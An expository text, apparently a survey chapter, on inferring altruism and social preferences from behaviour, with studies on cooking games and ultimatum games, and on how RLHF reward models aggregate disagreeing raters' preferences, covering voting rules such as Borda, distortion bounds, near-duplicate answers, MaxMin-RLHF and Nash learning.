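*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) takes this scale from a 1966 article by Jack Sawyer. A person with $\lambda = 1$ values the other's welfare as much as their own, while a person with $\lambda = -1$ values the other's loss as much as their own gain.

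A single weight can't describe someone who is generous when ahead and resentful when behind. In the *Ultimatum Game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. A rejection leaves both with nothing. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2024) describes a recurring finding that people tend to reject offers that unfairly favour the other player. Under the linear formula, rejecting 10 cents out of a dollar is worthwhile only if $10 + 90\lambda < 0$, so $\lambda$ must be below −0.11. The same person might well share in the coin example, which requires $\lambda$ above 0.33.

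In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin let the weight depend on who is ahead:

$$U = (1-w)\,x + w\,y, \qquad w = \begin{cases}\rho & \text{if } x > y\\ \sigma & \text{if } x < y\end{cases}$$

Here a weight of $w$ corresponds to $\lambda = w/(1-w)$, so $w = 1/3$ matches $\lambda = 0.5$. The full model also lowers $w$ when the other person has behaved badly.

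Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of *inequity aversion* instead assumes that people dislike gaps. For $N$ people with payoffs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, person $i$ has utility

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{k_{\text{envy}}}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(x_j-x_i,\,0) - \frac{k_{\text{guilt}}}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(x_i-x_j,\,0)$$

The first penalty applies when others have more, and the second when they have less. With two people, this is the Charness–Rabin formula with $\rho = k_{\text{guilt}}$ and $\sigma = -k_{\text{envy}}$.

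The table shows what three people would do if they never made mistakes. In each pair, the first number is the person's own coins.

| Choice | Linear, λ = 0.5 | Charness–Rabin, ρ = 1/3, σ = 0.1 | Fehr–Schmidt, guilt 1/3, envy 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) or (8, 6) | (8, 6) | (8, 6) | (8, 6) |
| (8, 8) or (7, 12) | (7, 12) | (8, 8) | (8, 8) |
| (8, 8) or (8, 14) | (8, 14) | (8, 14) | (8, 8) |
| (1, 9) or (0, 0) | (1, 9) | (1, 9) | (0, 0) |

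All three share in the original coin choice, so we can't tell from that choice alone which formula describes a person. An assistant that had settled on the wrong formula would have particular trouble with the third row, where the Fehr–Schmidt person would rather the stranger didn't get six extra coins, even though the coins cost that person nothing.

### When generosity pays

Suppose a selfish person expects the stranger to give 3 coins back later. Sharing is then worth 8 + 3 = 11 to them, the same as it is worth to someone with $\lambda = 0.5$. Keeping the coins is worth 10 to both. The Boltzmann rule therefore gives both people the same probability of sharing for any $\beta$, so an observer who starts out thinking the person is equally likely to be either type will still think so after a thousand choices.

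Changing the size of the gift may not help. If the selfish person expects to get half of any gift back, a gift of $y$ coins is worth $y/2$ to each of them.

Making repayment impossible helps. If the stranger is anonymous and the two will never meet again, sharing is worth only 8 to the selfish person, so a single act of sharing is again strong evidence of altruism, as in the original example.

This works only if the person believes the choice is anonymous. It also assumes that anonymity doesn't change how much they care. Someone who keeps the coins might be selfish, or might care about people they can see and much less about people they can't.

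### Watching people with different partners

Villin and Dimitrakakis study the same problem in games that last many steps. Each of the $n$ players in a group has an *intrinsic reward* $r_i$, which is what they want for themselves, and an altruism weight $\lambda_i$. They act on the combination

$$R_i = r_i(s, a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i} r_k(s, a_k)$$

If everyone's weight is −1, the players' rewards sum to zero and the game is purely competitive. If everyone's weight is $n-1$, all the players have the same reward. The players follow the Boltzmann rule, and each responds correctly to how the others play.

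Watching one group can't reveal the weights. Let $\bar r_k(s)$ be the average intrinsic reward that player $k$ gets in situation $s$. Now replace every player with a selfish one whose intrinsic reward is

$$\tilde r_i(s,a_i) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i} \bar r_k(s)$$

These selfish players behave exactly like the originals. Suppose Ann helps Ben deliver soup because he enjoys deliveries and she cares about him. She would behave the same way if she didn't care about Ben but enjoyed seeing soup delivered.

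We can tell the two explanations apart by giving Ann a second partner, Cara, who enjoys cooking soup but gets nothing out of delivering it. If Ann cares about her partners, she will help Cara cook, but if she just likes deliveries, she will keep working towards them.

The two groups of partners also have to behave differently enough. A partner is part of Ann's environment, because what the partner does affects where her actions lead. Changing partners therefore gives an observer something like the two environments that can identify a single person's reward. The same rank test applies, with each group treated as an environment and the transition matrix for each of Ann's actions averaged over what her partners in that group do. The test fails if the two groups act alike. If the groups pass, moving Ann's rewards between now and later can't disguise altruism, because adding a constant is the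 only change to her rewards that still fits her behavior with both groups.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove the result for $n+1$ people who play in groups of $n$. If an observer sees each person in two groups that pass the test, the behaviour determines every altruism weight exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. In the best case, three groups are enough. The proof assumes that the partners' welfare varies from one situation to another, because otherwise an observer couldn't tell from Ann's behaviour whether she cared about it.

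The theorem also relies on the strong assumptions that players already know what the others want and that each player cares equally about all the others. If Ann is fond of Ben and indifferent to Cara, she has two altruism weights, but the method can represent only one.

### A kitchen with spiteful chefs

The rank condition is hard to check in practice, and Villin and Dimitrakakis use Bayesian inference instead. Their main method first estimates each player's policy from the demonstrations. It then searches for intrinsic rewards and altruism weights under which every policy is close to a Boltzmann response to the other players' policies.

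The experimenters tested the method in a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef earned a point for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for either. All three were slightly spiteful, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0. After the method inferred what the chefs wanted, the experimenters replaced one chef with an artificial partner and varied the partner's altruism weight from hostile to very generous. The remaining chef acted selfishly.

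The last column of the table shows how much that chef's results differed from the results with a partner given the true rewards. Random guessing would score about 1 on all three measures.

| Method | Error in altruism weights | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the partner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method, three groups | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Main method, one group | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
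| Earlier multi-agent IRL method, one group | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | 0.548 |

All the methods had the same total number of demonstrations, so the improvement came from seeing different pairs of chefs. With demonstrations from one group, the altruism weights were fairly accurate, and the larger error was in what the chefs wanted for themselves. That error can make a partner that is meant to be kind unhelpful or even harmful. With the earlier method, making the partner more altruistic did not make the other chef better off, and sometimes made them worse off.

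The comparison with cloning is less informative because a cloned policy has no altruism weight to increase. It therefore kept behaving like a slightly spiteful chef even when the test required a generous one.

Estimates from one group's behaviour were also more accurate in some tests than the theory might suggest. In random three-player games, a slower method that computes the full equilibrium for each candidate reward had an altruism error of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four groups. Since one group's behaviour can't determine how much the players care about others, much of this accuracy probably came from assumptions built into the method, such as a preference for intrinsic rewards near a default value. The method was less reliable with four players.

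Every chef in these experiments was a program that followed the Boltzmann rule, as the theory assumes. Villin and Dimitrakakis used no human data, and they say it is unclear whether their measures of imperfect play capture human irrationality.

### Onions, bridges and two groups of Americans

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied IRL to people. The researchers recruited 300 US adults online, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, and had them play another version of the cooking game. Two chefs worked in separate kitchens, and each soup took three onions. The left chef had onions close to the stove, while the right chef had to walk much further for them. The left chef could put an onion on a bridge between the kitchens for the other to use, but this took time away from making their own soup.

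Each participant played three one-minute rounds, with the easy kitchen in the first and third and the hard one in the second. The other chef was always a program, although participants didn't know this. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

In the first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup they delivered, or about one for every seven soups, and Latino participants shared 0.24, or about one for every four. The difference was statistically significant only in that round, and it was less than half a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped heavily. In each group, the standard deviation was larger than the average, which suggests that many people shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot.

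We can't be sure the difference was cultural, because women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group. Oliveira and colleagues mention gender and political leaning as other influences on sharing that deserve study.

They then took the 2,958 occasions in the first round when a participant picked up an onion and carried it somewhere, including 476 when the participant took it to the bridge. Using maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network, they learned one reward function from the Latino participants' data and another from the White participants'. To compare the two, they divided the average reward along a path to the bridge by the average reward along a path to the participant's own pot. The ratio was higher for the reward learned from Latino participants, and it stayed higher in six new kitchen layouts without further training.

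This shows that IRL can preserve a difference between two sets of demonstrations, but not that the difference was in how much people cared about others. A participant might have shared in the hope of getting help back, or because the other chef kept asking. Oliveira and colleagues didn't measure what participants believed or intended. Their design doesn't separate these explanations either, though using different partners or making participants anonymous might.

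### From onions to money

Oliveira and colleagues also gave the learned values to agents in a different task. At each of 100 steps, an agent could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents had random expenses, but the donor received a much larger salary. The agent trained on Latino participants' data donated more often than the one trained on White participants' data.

To connect the two tasks, the researchers decided by hand that "the other agent has an onion" was an instance of "the other agent has the resource", and that "onions in the pot" was an instance of "I have the resource". They then carried the weights over:

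| Training data | The other agent has the resource | I have the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Never shares | 0 | 1 |
| White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Always shares | 1 | 1 |

These weights work much like values of $\lambda$. If a researcher gives one agent a weight of 0.27 on another's having money and gives a second agent a weight of 0.08, the first unsurprisingly donates more. People did the hard part of the generalisation, which was recognising that onions in one task correspond to money in the other.

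The participants never played the donation game, so we don't know whether the agents' donations resemble theirs. Oliveira and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest testing it. People's generosity in one setting can be a poor guide to their generosity in another. In a study that Oliveira and colleagues cite, Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

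Participants received the same pay however many soups they delivered, so sharing an onion lowered their score but not their pay. The gap between the groups might shrink or grow if sharing also reduced their pay. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, says in the University of Washington's account of the study that he expects the approach to scale with more varied data, and that a company could potentially tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. The experiment tested only two groups and one kind of generosity, which is far from enough evidence to support that.

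### Concern for others can change

In the second round of the cooking game, the experimenters randomly assigned half the participants to a partner that gave them onions. Back in the easy kitchen, these participants shared about twice as much per soup as they had in the first round, while participants whose partner hadn't helped them shared about the same as before. One minute of kindness can change a person's altruism weight, so the weight is hardly a fixed trait. This is a problem for any method that assumes the same weight in every group.

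Zhang and colleagues found that people can also adopt someone else's dislike of inequality, even when acting on it costs them money. In their first experiment, 200 people responded to Ultimatum Game offers of 10% to 90% of the sum. Like most people, they often rejected offers that left them with much less than the proposer, but seldom those that left them with much more.

Next, they made decisions on behalf of a "teacher", who told them after each choice whether they should have accepted the offer. For half the participants, the teacher wanted to reject all unequal offers, including those that favoured the teacher. For the other half, the teacher objected only to getting the smaller share. Finally, the participants played for themselves again.

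Those with the strictly egalitarian teacher now rejected more of the offers that favoured them. The rejection rate rose by about 9 percentage points when the offer gave them 70% of the money, and by 12 points when it gave them 90%. With the other teacher, these rates didn't change significantly.

Zhang and colleagues compared models of how participants learned what the teacher wanted. In one model, participants learned separately for each size of offer whether to accept or reject it. In another, they used each piece of feedback to update their estimates of the teacher's envy and guilt, the two weights in the Fehr–Schmidt formula. The second model predicted participants' choices better. This fits the candy experiments, in which people's judgments matched a model that inferred preferences from choices.

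The second experiment tested this more directly by withholding the teacher's feedback on the most unequal offers. Participants deciding for the egalitarian teacher increasingly rejected offers of 90% anyway, so they had inferred a general preference from milder cases. The evidence that they adopted the preference for themselves is weaker. When they played for their own money, their rejection rate for these offers rose by 6 percentage points, which wasn't quite statistically significant ($p = 0.060$).

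A system that learns from people's generosity while interacting with them may therefore change what it is meant to measure. If it behaves selfishly, people may share less, and it will then infer that they care less about others.

### Altruism as one value among several

People weigh concern for others against other values, such as honesty and loyalty. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a method that learns a reward for each of several named values, which they call the value's *grounding*. They call the weights a person puts on these values the person's *value system*. The linear altruism formula is a special case with two values, one's own welfare and the other person's.

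Two people can care equally about fairness and still disagree about what is fair. One might want to split money equally, while the other wants to give more to whoever is poorer. A system that defines fairness as an equal split may infer that the second person cares less about fairness.

Someone also has to list the relevant values before learning starts. If the list leaves out gratitude, for example, the method may attribute a returned favour to generosity.

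### Social preferences that engineers choose

Much of the research on artificial agents with social preferences doesn't infer those preferences from people. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) built the Fehr–Schmidt penalties into agents' rewards. Groups of five agents played two games in which selfish behaviour pays off immediately but leaves everyone worse off later. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. In *Harvest*, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many in one place.

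Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games. Guilt was most useful in *Cleanup*, where it made free-riding less attractive. Envy was more useful in *Harvest*, where one envious agent out of five was enough because that agent punished those who took too much. The best results came from an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. Hughes and colleagues found these values by trying many, so they are evidence about what makes the agents cooperate, not about how people feel. Fehr and Schmidt argued that people mind being behind more than being ahead, but according to Hughes and colleagues the evidence for this is mixed.

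These agents could see the others' exact rewards, which people can't do. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent instead learns to predict its own reward and uses that prediction to judge what others get from their situations. In a later version of the river game, purely benevolent agents that could see the true rewards collected the most apples, about 1,530, but the worst-off agent got none. Inequity-averse agents that relied on their own predictions collected about 12% fewer apples, and each got roughly a fifth of the total.

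Judging others by one's own tastes works best when everyone wants the same things. Mohamed and colleagues also made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents. Agents that relied on their own predictions still divided the rewards more evenly than agents that saw the true rewards. But under every method, the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and ended up with about twice the reward.

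### Should a system copy what it finds?

The answer depends on what the system is for. A system that predicts whether a driver will let someone merge needs the driver's actual altruism weight, however low. A system that spends a person's money for them probably also needs that weight, since it isn't obvious that the system should be more generous with their savings than they would be.

A system that works alongside people doesn't have to share their attitudes toward one another. In the simulated kitchen, all the demonstrations came from spiteful chefs, but the artificial partner could still be helpful because it learned only the chefs' intrinsic rewards from the data, and the experimenters set its altruism weight. A cloned policy can't separate the chefs' rewards from their spite, so it copies both.

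Oliveira and colleagues prefer to let a system learn the values of the community it works in. They argue that no single moral code would suit all cultures, and any altruism weight an engineer picks reflects somebody's values. But a community's average can misrepresent its members. The reward learned from Latino participants would be wrong for a Latino user who never shares, as would the one learned from White participants for a generous White user. Assigning people a weight by ethnicity would be stereotyping, even if the averages were accurate.

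Prejudice is harder to handle, because it involves caring about some people less than others. Suppose a person has an altruism weight of 0.5 towards their own group and 0 towards everyone else, and makes the coin choice equally often with insiders and outsiders. With $\beta = 1$, they share 73% of the time with their own group and 12% of the time with outsiders, or 43% overall. A model with a single weight fits that average with $\lambda \approx 0.28$, so the person appears mildly kind to everyone. A model with a separate weight for each group would reveal the prejudice, but a system that acted on those weights would also favour the person's own group over outsiders.

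Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could learn stereotypes and discrimination that are common in the community. They also warn that someone could use it to imitate a person's cultural identity and win that person's trust. They suggest filtering what the system learns from and what it does to block discriminatory or illegal behaviour. Somebody still has to decide which differences in treatment are unacceptable, and observing a community that discriminates won't settle that.

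## What happens when many people's preferences become one objective?

RLHF usually trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons, without telling it who made which. If the raters all want the same thing and sometimes slip, pooling their judgments averages out the slips. If they want different things, the reward model still gives each answer a single score, and those scores settle the disagreement. Training on pooled comparisons is therefore a kind of election, with raters as voters and answers as candidates. (How much each rater cares about other people is a separate question.)

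### The voting rule inside the reward model

In the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed ranking candidates by how well they do on average against all the others. In RLHF, an answer's *Borda score* is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. With unlimited data and a score for each answer that can be set independently, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda score.

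The proof is short. Fix a prompt, and let $D$ be the distribution that supplies the answers for comparison. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$. The logistic loss is

$$L(r) = -E_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

and its derivative with respect to one answer's score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\; E_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

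At the best fit this is zero, so

$$\text{Borda}(y) = E_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = E_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so answers with higher Borda scores always have higher rewards. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF.

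Suppose 51 raters rank A over B over C, and 49 rank B over C over A. C is a slightly worse wording of B.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 | 0 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 0.745 | 0.71 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 0.245 | −0.80 |

B wins easily, although a majority prefers A to each of the other options. The fitted rewards imply that 67% of people prefer B to A, but only 49% do. If C is removed, A wins by 51 to 49.

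Reinforcement learning can turn this into a large change in behaviour. Suppose the starting model writes each available answer equally often and $\alpha = 0.1$. The best policy then writes A 60% of the time if C is unavailable, but less than 0.1% of the time if C is available.

There is a case for B as the winner. Borda's rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and nobody ranks B last, while 49 people rank A last. Critics reply that the rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. The case for B is also rather weak here, because B avoids last place only when somebody adds a worse version of it to the ballot.

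If developers first replace the judgments of each pair with the majority's choice, the fitted scores instead follow the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. A beats both rivals, so it comes first with or without C. But every label involving A now favours A, so the best-fitting score gap between A and B is infinite unless training penalises large scores. If two of A's supporters switched to the other ranking, A would fall from first place to last.

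### How near-duplicates change the winner

C helps B because B beats C more often than A does. Adding an exact copy of an answer can also change the result. Suppose 60% of raters put answer X first and 40% put it last, and 75% prefer Y to Z. X has a Borda score of 0.60 and Y has 0.575, so X wins. Now add an exact copy of Z, the least popular answer. X still beats each rival 60% of the time, so its score stays at 0.60. But Y now beats two rivals 75% of the time instead of one, so its score rises to 0.633 and Y wins.

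Language models create this situation without anyone intending it. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's answers to a prompt tend to be many paraphrases of a few ideas. How many paraphrases of each idea end up in the data depends on how the developer samples and filters answers, and has little to do with what people want. Software can remove exact copies before training, but deciding whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing is much harder.

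### Information that the reward model doesn't have

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement between raters as one case of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context usually includes the rater's identity, any passing influence on a single person's choices, and, if a developer merges data from two projects, the instructions each rater followed.

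In their example, a company trains an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and would lose 1 point because they find the information slightly annoying, while the other 20% would gain 10 points from it. Including the information is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses without it.

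Borda's rule misses the 10 points because it uses only the order of each person's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, in effect, it replaces each person's utility for an answer with that answer's percentile among all the answers, then averages the percentiles. This usually gives less weight to very strong preferences. That harms the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

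The fit ranks answers by average utility if the hidden influences are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, and if that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. This covers many kinds of random error, but not an answer that matters a great deal to some people and hardly at all to others. Even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair, the fit can get the order wrong. In the first example, suppose A's supporters value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the others value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 5.1, 1.5 and 0.5, in the same order as the majority votes, yet the reward model puts B first.

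### How much welfare can be lost?

A different fitting method wouldn't fully solve this, because comparisons don't contain enough information about how strongly people feel. Two very different populations of Boltzmann choosers (with $\beta = 1$) can produce the same data:

| Population | Judgments favouring A over B | Average reward of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 0.41 | 60% | +0.41 |
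| 80% prefer A by 1.10, and 20% prefer B by 10 | 60% | −1.12 |

Any rule that relies on these judgments alone has to treat the two populations alike. If it picks A, it makes the second population worse off on average, and if it picks B, it does the same to the first.

*Distortion* measures the worst-case loss when everyone's rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. For each population that could have produced the data, we divide the highest average reward that any policy could give people by the average reward they get from the policy in question. The distortion is the largest of these ratios. A distortion of 5 means that people might get only a fifth of the average reward they could have had.

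Halpern and colleagues report bounds that Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang proved in 2025 for Boltzmann raters. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case distortion of the Bradley–Terry method is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and at most on the order of $\beta^2$. If each rater makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion much below $\beta/2$. More reliable raters, who have a higher $\beta$, make the problem worse because a very reliable rater picks the better answer whether it is slightly or much better, so the choices reveal less about how much better it is.

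One comparison per rater can't distinguish indifference from an even split between people with strong opposing views. That difference can affect which answer is best. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, under some assumptions about its structure. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

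### When a unanimous preference loses

If each answer's score can be set independently, the Bradley–Terry fit respects *unanimity*, meaning that an answer everyone prefers to another gets the higher score. A practical reward model computes scores from features of the text so that it can score answers nobody has compared. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the fit can then violate unanimity, even when each rater ranks answers by a weighted sum of the same features the model uses.

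Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, with an example that needs only one rater. In the table's numerical version, the rater gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. The reward model also uses two weights, but their squares must add up to 1.

| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to the rater | Fitted score |
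|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | about −0.01 |

The rater prefers c to b, but the fitted reward ranks b higher. Both comparisons with a involve a large difference in the first feature, so the loss is lowest when almost all of the limited weight goes to that feature. The features of b and c differ so little that the choice between them hardly affects the loss.

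When several raters disagree about the same pair, a large score gap in either direction makes someone's judgment very improbable under the model. The loss therefore discourages large weights, so nobody has to impose a limit on them.

More flexible reward models don't necessarily fix this. Hollender and Kraiczy construct violations with just three voters for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. They also construct violations for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the parameters. These are worst cases, and they don't show how often real reward models fail. Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy suggest thinking of the voters as a few written principles, which can agree much more often. A violation would then mean that an answer gets a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more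 toxic.

### Who the raters are, and whether lying pays

The result of an election also depends on who votes. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. In the college example, the voters are paying customers, which is why low-income students are a small minority. Raters may also influence what they vote on. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, note that Anthropic's crowdworkers could talk to the models about any topic they liked. Because each judgment adds one term to the loss, a contractor who judges 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of one who judges 100, unless the developer corrects for it.

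Raters can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the first example, A's 51 supporters lose when they answer honestly. Suppose they all claim to prefer C to B. B's score falls to 0.49 and C's rises to 0.50, so A wins with 0.51. But if B's supporters expect this, they can also claim to prefer C to B. C then scores 0.745 and wins, although all 100 raters prefer B to C. B's supporters still gain from the lie, since they prefer C to A.

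The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when at least three candidates can win, every rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance either lets one voter always decide the winner or sometimes rewards voters for lying about their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to such manipulation as an unsolved problem for learned voting rules.

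Lying about preferences is probably a minor concern when the raters are hired contractors. At least 48 of A's 51 supporters would have to lie for A to win, and they would need to know how everyone else was voting. An organised group of users rating a chatbot's answers with the same aim would be better placed to try it.

### Rules that satisfy chosen axioms

One response is to decide which properties the voting rule should have and change the training to guarantee them. Procaccia and colleagues do this for near-duplicates. Their method represents each answer as a point in space and gives it a weight equal to the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the data. It then multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both answers. When somebody copies Z, Z and its copy split Z's original weight, and X wins again.

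Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding an answer to the data changes the scores as little as we like if it is similar enough to an existing answer. The proof assumes that people value similar answers similarly, so their choices between near-duplicates are close to coin flips. The first example breaks this assumption because all 100 raters prefer B to C, but B still wins under the new method. With a weight of 1/2 on A and 1/4 each on B and C, the weighted Borda scores are 0.62 for B and 0.505 for A, counting an answer's comparison with itself as half a win.

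Procaccia and colleagues' experiment used one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards both times. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, and no people took part. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas a typical generated answer appears in only one. Somebody also has to choose the space that determines which answers count as similar.

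To satisfy unanimity, Ge and colleagues adapted a voting rule that doesn't work by minimising a loss. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data. If the differences between compared answers all have the same size and point in every direction of the feature space equally often, then under some further assumptions a fitted linear reward satisfies unanimity. The fitted reward can still contradict the majority, even when the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking. A developer would also have to select comparisons carefully to get close to such even coverage.

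### Scores that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep pooled comparisons but have the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, an answer has a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. The spread represents hidden context, so it doesn't disappear with more data.

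A developer can use the spread in an answer's scores to avoid answers that some people would strongly object to. Suppose one answer has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first is better on average, but its 1st-percentile score is −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the second. A cautious policy would choose the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a 2022 dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the data given to the reward model didn't show which criterion they had used. The test used *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

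| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, using the first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution made the reward model worse on jailbreaks until the developers also used that distribution cautiously. The method did, however, detect the hidden context. In the version with means and standard deviations, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

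These figures measure how reward models scored written answers, not how a chatbot trained with those models would behave. If the labels had included which question the raters were answering, training two reward models would have been simpler. The method is more useful when the labels lack this information. Its main drawback is that a cautious policy may avoid an answer just because it is controversial.

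### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits a separate reward $r_g$ to each group of raters $g$, then trains the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group does worst:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; E_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The groups may come from demographic data or from patterns in people's choices. A majority doesn't get more weight than a minority simply for being larger. If the rewards are correct, no other policy gives the worst-off group a higher reward after subtracting the KL penalty.

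But comparisons don't fix the zero point of each group's rewards, and this objective depends on it. In the college example, suppose high-income students have a reward of 1 for an answer without the grant information and 0 for an answer with it, while low-income students have a reward of 0 without it and 10 with it. If the assistant includes the information with probability $q$, the groups' expected rewards are $1-q$ and $10q$. Ignoring the KL penalty, the smaller of the two is highest at $q = 1/11$, so the assistant mentions the grant only about 9% of the time.

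High-income students can afford college anyway, so we might add 9 points to both of their rewards. Their choices would stay the same, but the groups would now get $10-q$ and $10q$, and the best $q$ would be 91%. The policy depends almost entirely on a judgment about who is worse off, which the comparisons can't provide.

The result also depends on how people are grouped. The method doesn't protect a minority within a group, and a very small group with unusual wishes can determine the policy for everyone.

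### Nash learning from human feedback

No single score fits a cycle like the earlier one, in which two thirds of judgments favoured each of three answers over the next. Dong and colleagues show that a more detailed reward model can make such problems worse. It treats fewer different answers as identical, so it loses less information, but its finer distinctions can expose more cycles. In their experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

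*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids the single score. It treats training as a game between two policies, in which each writes an answer and the winner is the one people prefer. The solution is the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In practice, the policy trains against opponents based on its own earlier versions. For a single prompt with no KL penalty, the solution is what voting theorists call a *maximal lottery*. In the three-answer cycle, this lottery gives each answer a third of the time, and no opponent can beat it more than half the time. When one answer beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always gives that answer, so it chooses A in the first example, with or without C.

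The method also has the lowest worst-case distortion possible when each rater makes one comparison, about $\beta/2$ for large $\beta$. Halpern and colleagues report that a version of this guarantee still holds with a KL penalty. But even the best possible guarantee allows bad results. In the college example, 80% of people prefer to leave the grant information out, so without the penalty, the method always leaves it out. It also always chooses A on a 51–49 split and would always choose B if two raters changed sides. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery, but near-copies can. Training is also more complicated, because the reward of each answer depends on the opponent.

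### Giving different people different answers

The 51–49 dispute disappears if A's supporters get A and B's supporters get B. Training a separate reward model for every user would take far too many comparisons. Personalised methods instead learn a few reward components from everyone's data, then use a handful of comparisons from each user to estimate how much weight that user gives each component. A small add-on to the shared model can adapt its behaviour to each user.

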